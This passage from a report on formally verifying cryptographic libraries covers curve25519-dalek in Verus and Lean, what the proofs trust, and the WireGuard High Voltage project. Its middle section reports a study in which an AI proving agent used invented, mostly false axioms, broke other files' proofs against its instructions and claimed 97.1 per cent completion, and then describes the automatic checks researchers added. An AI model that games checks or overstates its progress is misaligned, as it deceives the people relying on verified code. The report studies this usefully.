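| Verus | 84 functions specified and 43 proved, out of 607 listed, in an April 2026 copy; probably finished since | Probably three people over five months |
| Lean | Version 0.1.0 in February 2026; at least 65 proofs by March | People for at least those 65; no breakdown for the rest |

The Verus figures come from the Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography* and were probably out of date by April. A few months later, a Stanford-led team worked with a complete Verus proof of the library and reported that three people had taken five months to develop it. Those developers appear to be the foundation's team.

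The Beneficial AI Foundation's *Curve25519-dalek* gives no totals for the Lean project, but a public file records whether each function has a translation, a draft specification, a formal specification or a proof. Reservoir's *Curve25519Dalek* (2026) dates the first release to 13 February. In March, Ehrenborg presented a benchmark that required a model to reproduce 65 of the project's proofs, so the project had at least that many.

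Signal uses only some of the 607 functions. The Beneficial AI Foundation's *Public interface of curve25519-dalek* counts 58 that Signal's code calls, 51 directly and seven through two other libraries, and marks these numbers as provisional. The 58 functions depend on others, such as field addition, so the full list for Signal is longer. Measuring progress against that full list would be more useful than giving a percentage of the whole library, and the foundation could publish the list using the call maps it already has.

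Part of the library had a proof long before either project. According to the library's documentation, dalek-cryptography's *Crate curve25519_dalek*, users can manually select field arithmetic from Fiat Cryptography, a project that generates code together with a proof. The foundation's projects are useful because they cover the default code and the curve operations built on the arithmetic.

### An AI system proves the library again

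The Stanford-led team tested whether an AI system could produce such a proof by itself. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) removed every proof from the finished Verus project, which left 1,178 gaps, and had an agent try to fill them. After 24 runs, which took 52 hours and cost $1,452, the agent reported that 97.1 per cent of the work was done.

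A manual audit found that eleven of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, ten of which were false. Verus had reported no errors because it accepts axioms without proof. Five more proofs passed on their own but broke proofs in other files. The agent's instructions had forbidden both adding axioms and breaking other proofs.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the instructions with automatic checks that run after every round of work. One compares the axioms with those present at the start, another reruns Verus on every file the agent edited, and a third rejects the round if the agent looked up the original proof in the project's history. They also started the agent in a new session for each attempt, because the invented axioms they traced all came from long sessions. In a new session, the same model proved correct versions of all eleven statements for $45.

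The main experiment was harder. The system, CryptoProver, received the code, the specifications of the public functions and a library of trusted facts about field arithmetic, and had to write all the intermediate specifications and proofs. Using Claude Fable 5, it finished in 11.4 hours and cost $467. Verus confirmed 2,031 checks with no errors.

Sun and colleagues compare this with the five months three people spent on the earlier proof. The comparison exaggerates the gain because those people also had to decide what the public functions should guarantee, while CryptoProver started with those guarantees and the field arithmetic. The earlier proof was also public, so the model may have seen parts of it in training, and no check on the project's history can prevent that.

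In a second test, CryptoProver verified a widely used Rust implementation of the cipher ChaCha20, which had no earlier proof for the tool to reproduce. People wrote the specification from the published standard. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors. Two of the team, including Clark Barrett, belong to the startup &Truth and so have a commercial interest in the result, but anyone can check the proofs by running Verus.

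The foundation also lets agents write proofs, so its projects need a similar automatic check on the axioms those proofs use.

### What users still have to trust

The foundation's two projects publish lists of what their proofs take for granted. Together with the list by Ho and colleagues, they give the following picture for a Rust library verified in Lean:

| Trusted part | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
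|---|---|---|
| Specification | It describes the wrong behaviour | People read it and test it on known answers |
| Charon and Aeneas | The Lean function differs from the Rust function | Researchers are working on proofs about Aeneas |
| Descriptions of outside code | A function from another library behaves differently | People read the descriptions |
| Lean's kernel | It accepts a false proof, as it did in summer 2026 | Other kernels check the proof |
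| Rust compiler | The finished program differs from the source code | Developers test the finished program |
| Hardware | The processor makes an error | Nothing in the proof |
| Timing | The time a calculation takes reveals a secret | Programmers follow special rules, and tools examine the finished program |

An error in Aeneas would be hard to notice. If it translated Rust's addition into addition without a size limit, the specification above would be easy to prove without any assumption about the limbs, but the real program could still overflow. The kernel would have checked a correct proof about a different function. Some Rust can also go through a second translator, Hax. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) uses Hax for other cryptographic code. Comparing the two translations of one function would expose some errors, much as checking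 a proof with a second kernel does.

The foundation's Lean project has two weak points of its own, both easy to fix. Its members sometimes change the Rust code so that Aeneas can translate it. They record every change in a public file, but a reader has to judge whether the changed function still behaves like the original. They had also planned an automatic check that nobody had edited the translated files, but had not yet switched it on.

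A larger gap is that the Lean project covers only the library's ordinary 64-bit version. The library also includes a version for Intel-type processors that handles several numbers at once, and uses it automatically where the processor allows, so on many desktop computers and servers part of the calculation happens in code outside the proof. Most phones have ARM processors and run the ordinary version, so the project covers the most important case for Signal. The proofs apply to release 4.2.0 of the library, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), and someone has to repeat the translation and repair the proofs for later releases.

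Timing must be checked separately because a specification of a function's results doesn't cover how long the function takes. For example, a function that compares a secret code with a guess and stops at the first wrong digit always gives the right answer, but an attacker who measures its speed can find the code one digit at a time. The programmers of curve25519-dalek avoid this by never letting a secret decide which instruction runs next or which part of memory the program reads, except in functions they mark as variable-time. A compiler could undo this protection while making the program faster. In the library's documentation, the programmers say they believe this does not happen "at least on x86_64 targets", which leaves out phones. Microsoft tests compiled SymCrypt programs for such leaks, but these tests can miss some.

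### High Voltage: the WireGuard handshake

Signal Shot benefits from Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. A lot of older software is written in C, which lacks this protection. High Voltage is an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of C in the Linux kernel that carry out the WireGuard handshake, in which two computers agree on keys before they exchange private data. Companies use WireGuard for virtual private networks, private 5G networks and industrial control systems.

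RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology, part of a US research institute, conceived the project and funds it, according to Galois' *High Voltage*. The page does not give the sum. Two teams have the same task:

| | Galois | Math, Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean |
| Tools for C | VST, an established set of tools | New tools, which the team helps to develop |
| Purpose | Show what AI can do with the best existing tools | Find out what newer tools can do, and improve them |
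| Published result by late August 2026 | None | None |

Both proofs would have to show that the code follows the WireGuard protocol and that it is memory-safe. In C, two pointers can refer to overlapping parts of memory, so writing a result may overwrite an input that the function still needs. Aeneas relies on Rust's rules to exclude this, so it can't help with the C code.

At the rate seL4 was verified, proving 1,200 lines correct would take between one and a half and three person-years, depending on whether the work of building its reusable tools is included. Galois hopes that AI can cut such work to days or weeks. If either team fails, the project is supposed to publish a detailed account of where the tools or the AI fell short, but Galois has set no public date for it.

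Comparing the two projects will not show whether Rocq or Lean is better for this work, because the teams differ in experience and tools. Galois would learn more from its own team's work if it recorded the hours people spent, how often they had to correct the specification, and what the AI cost. If Signal Shot kept the same record, the two projects could be compared on these measures. The people involved already know one another, as Tegmark lists Mike Dodds of Galois and Gopal Sarma of RAND among Signal Shot's collaborators.
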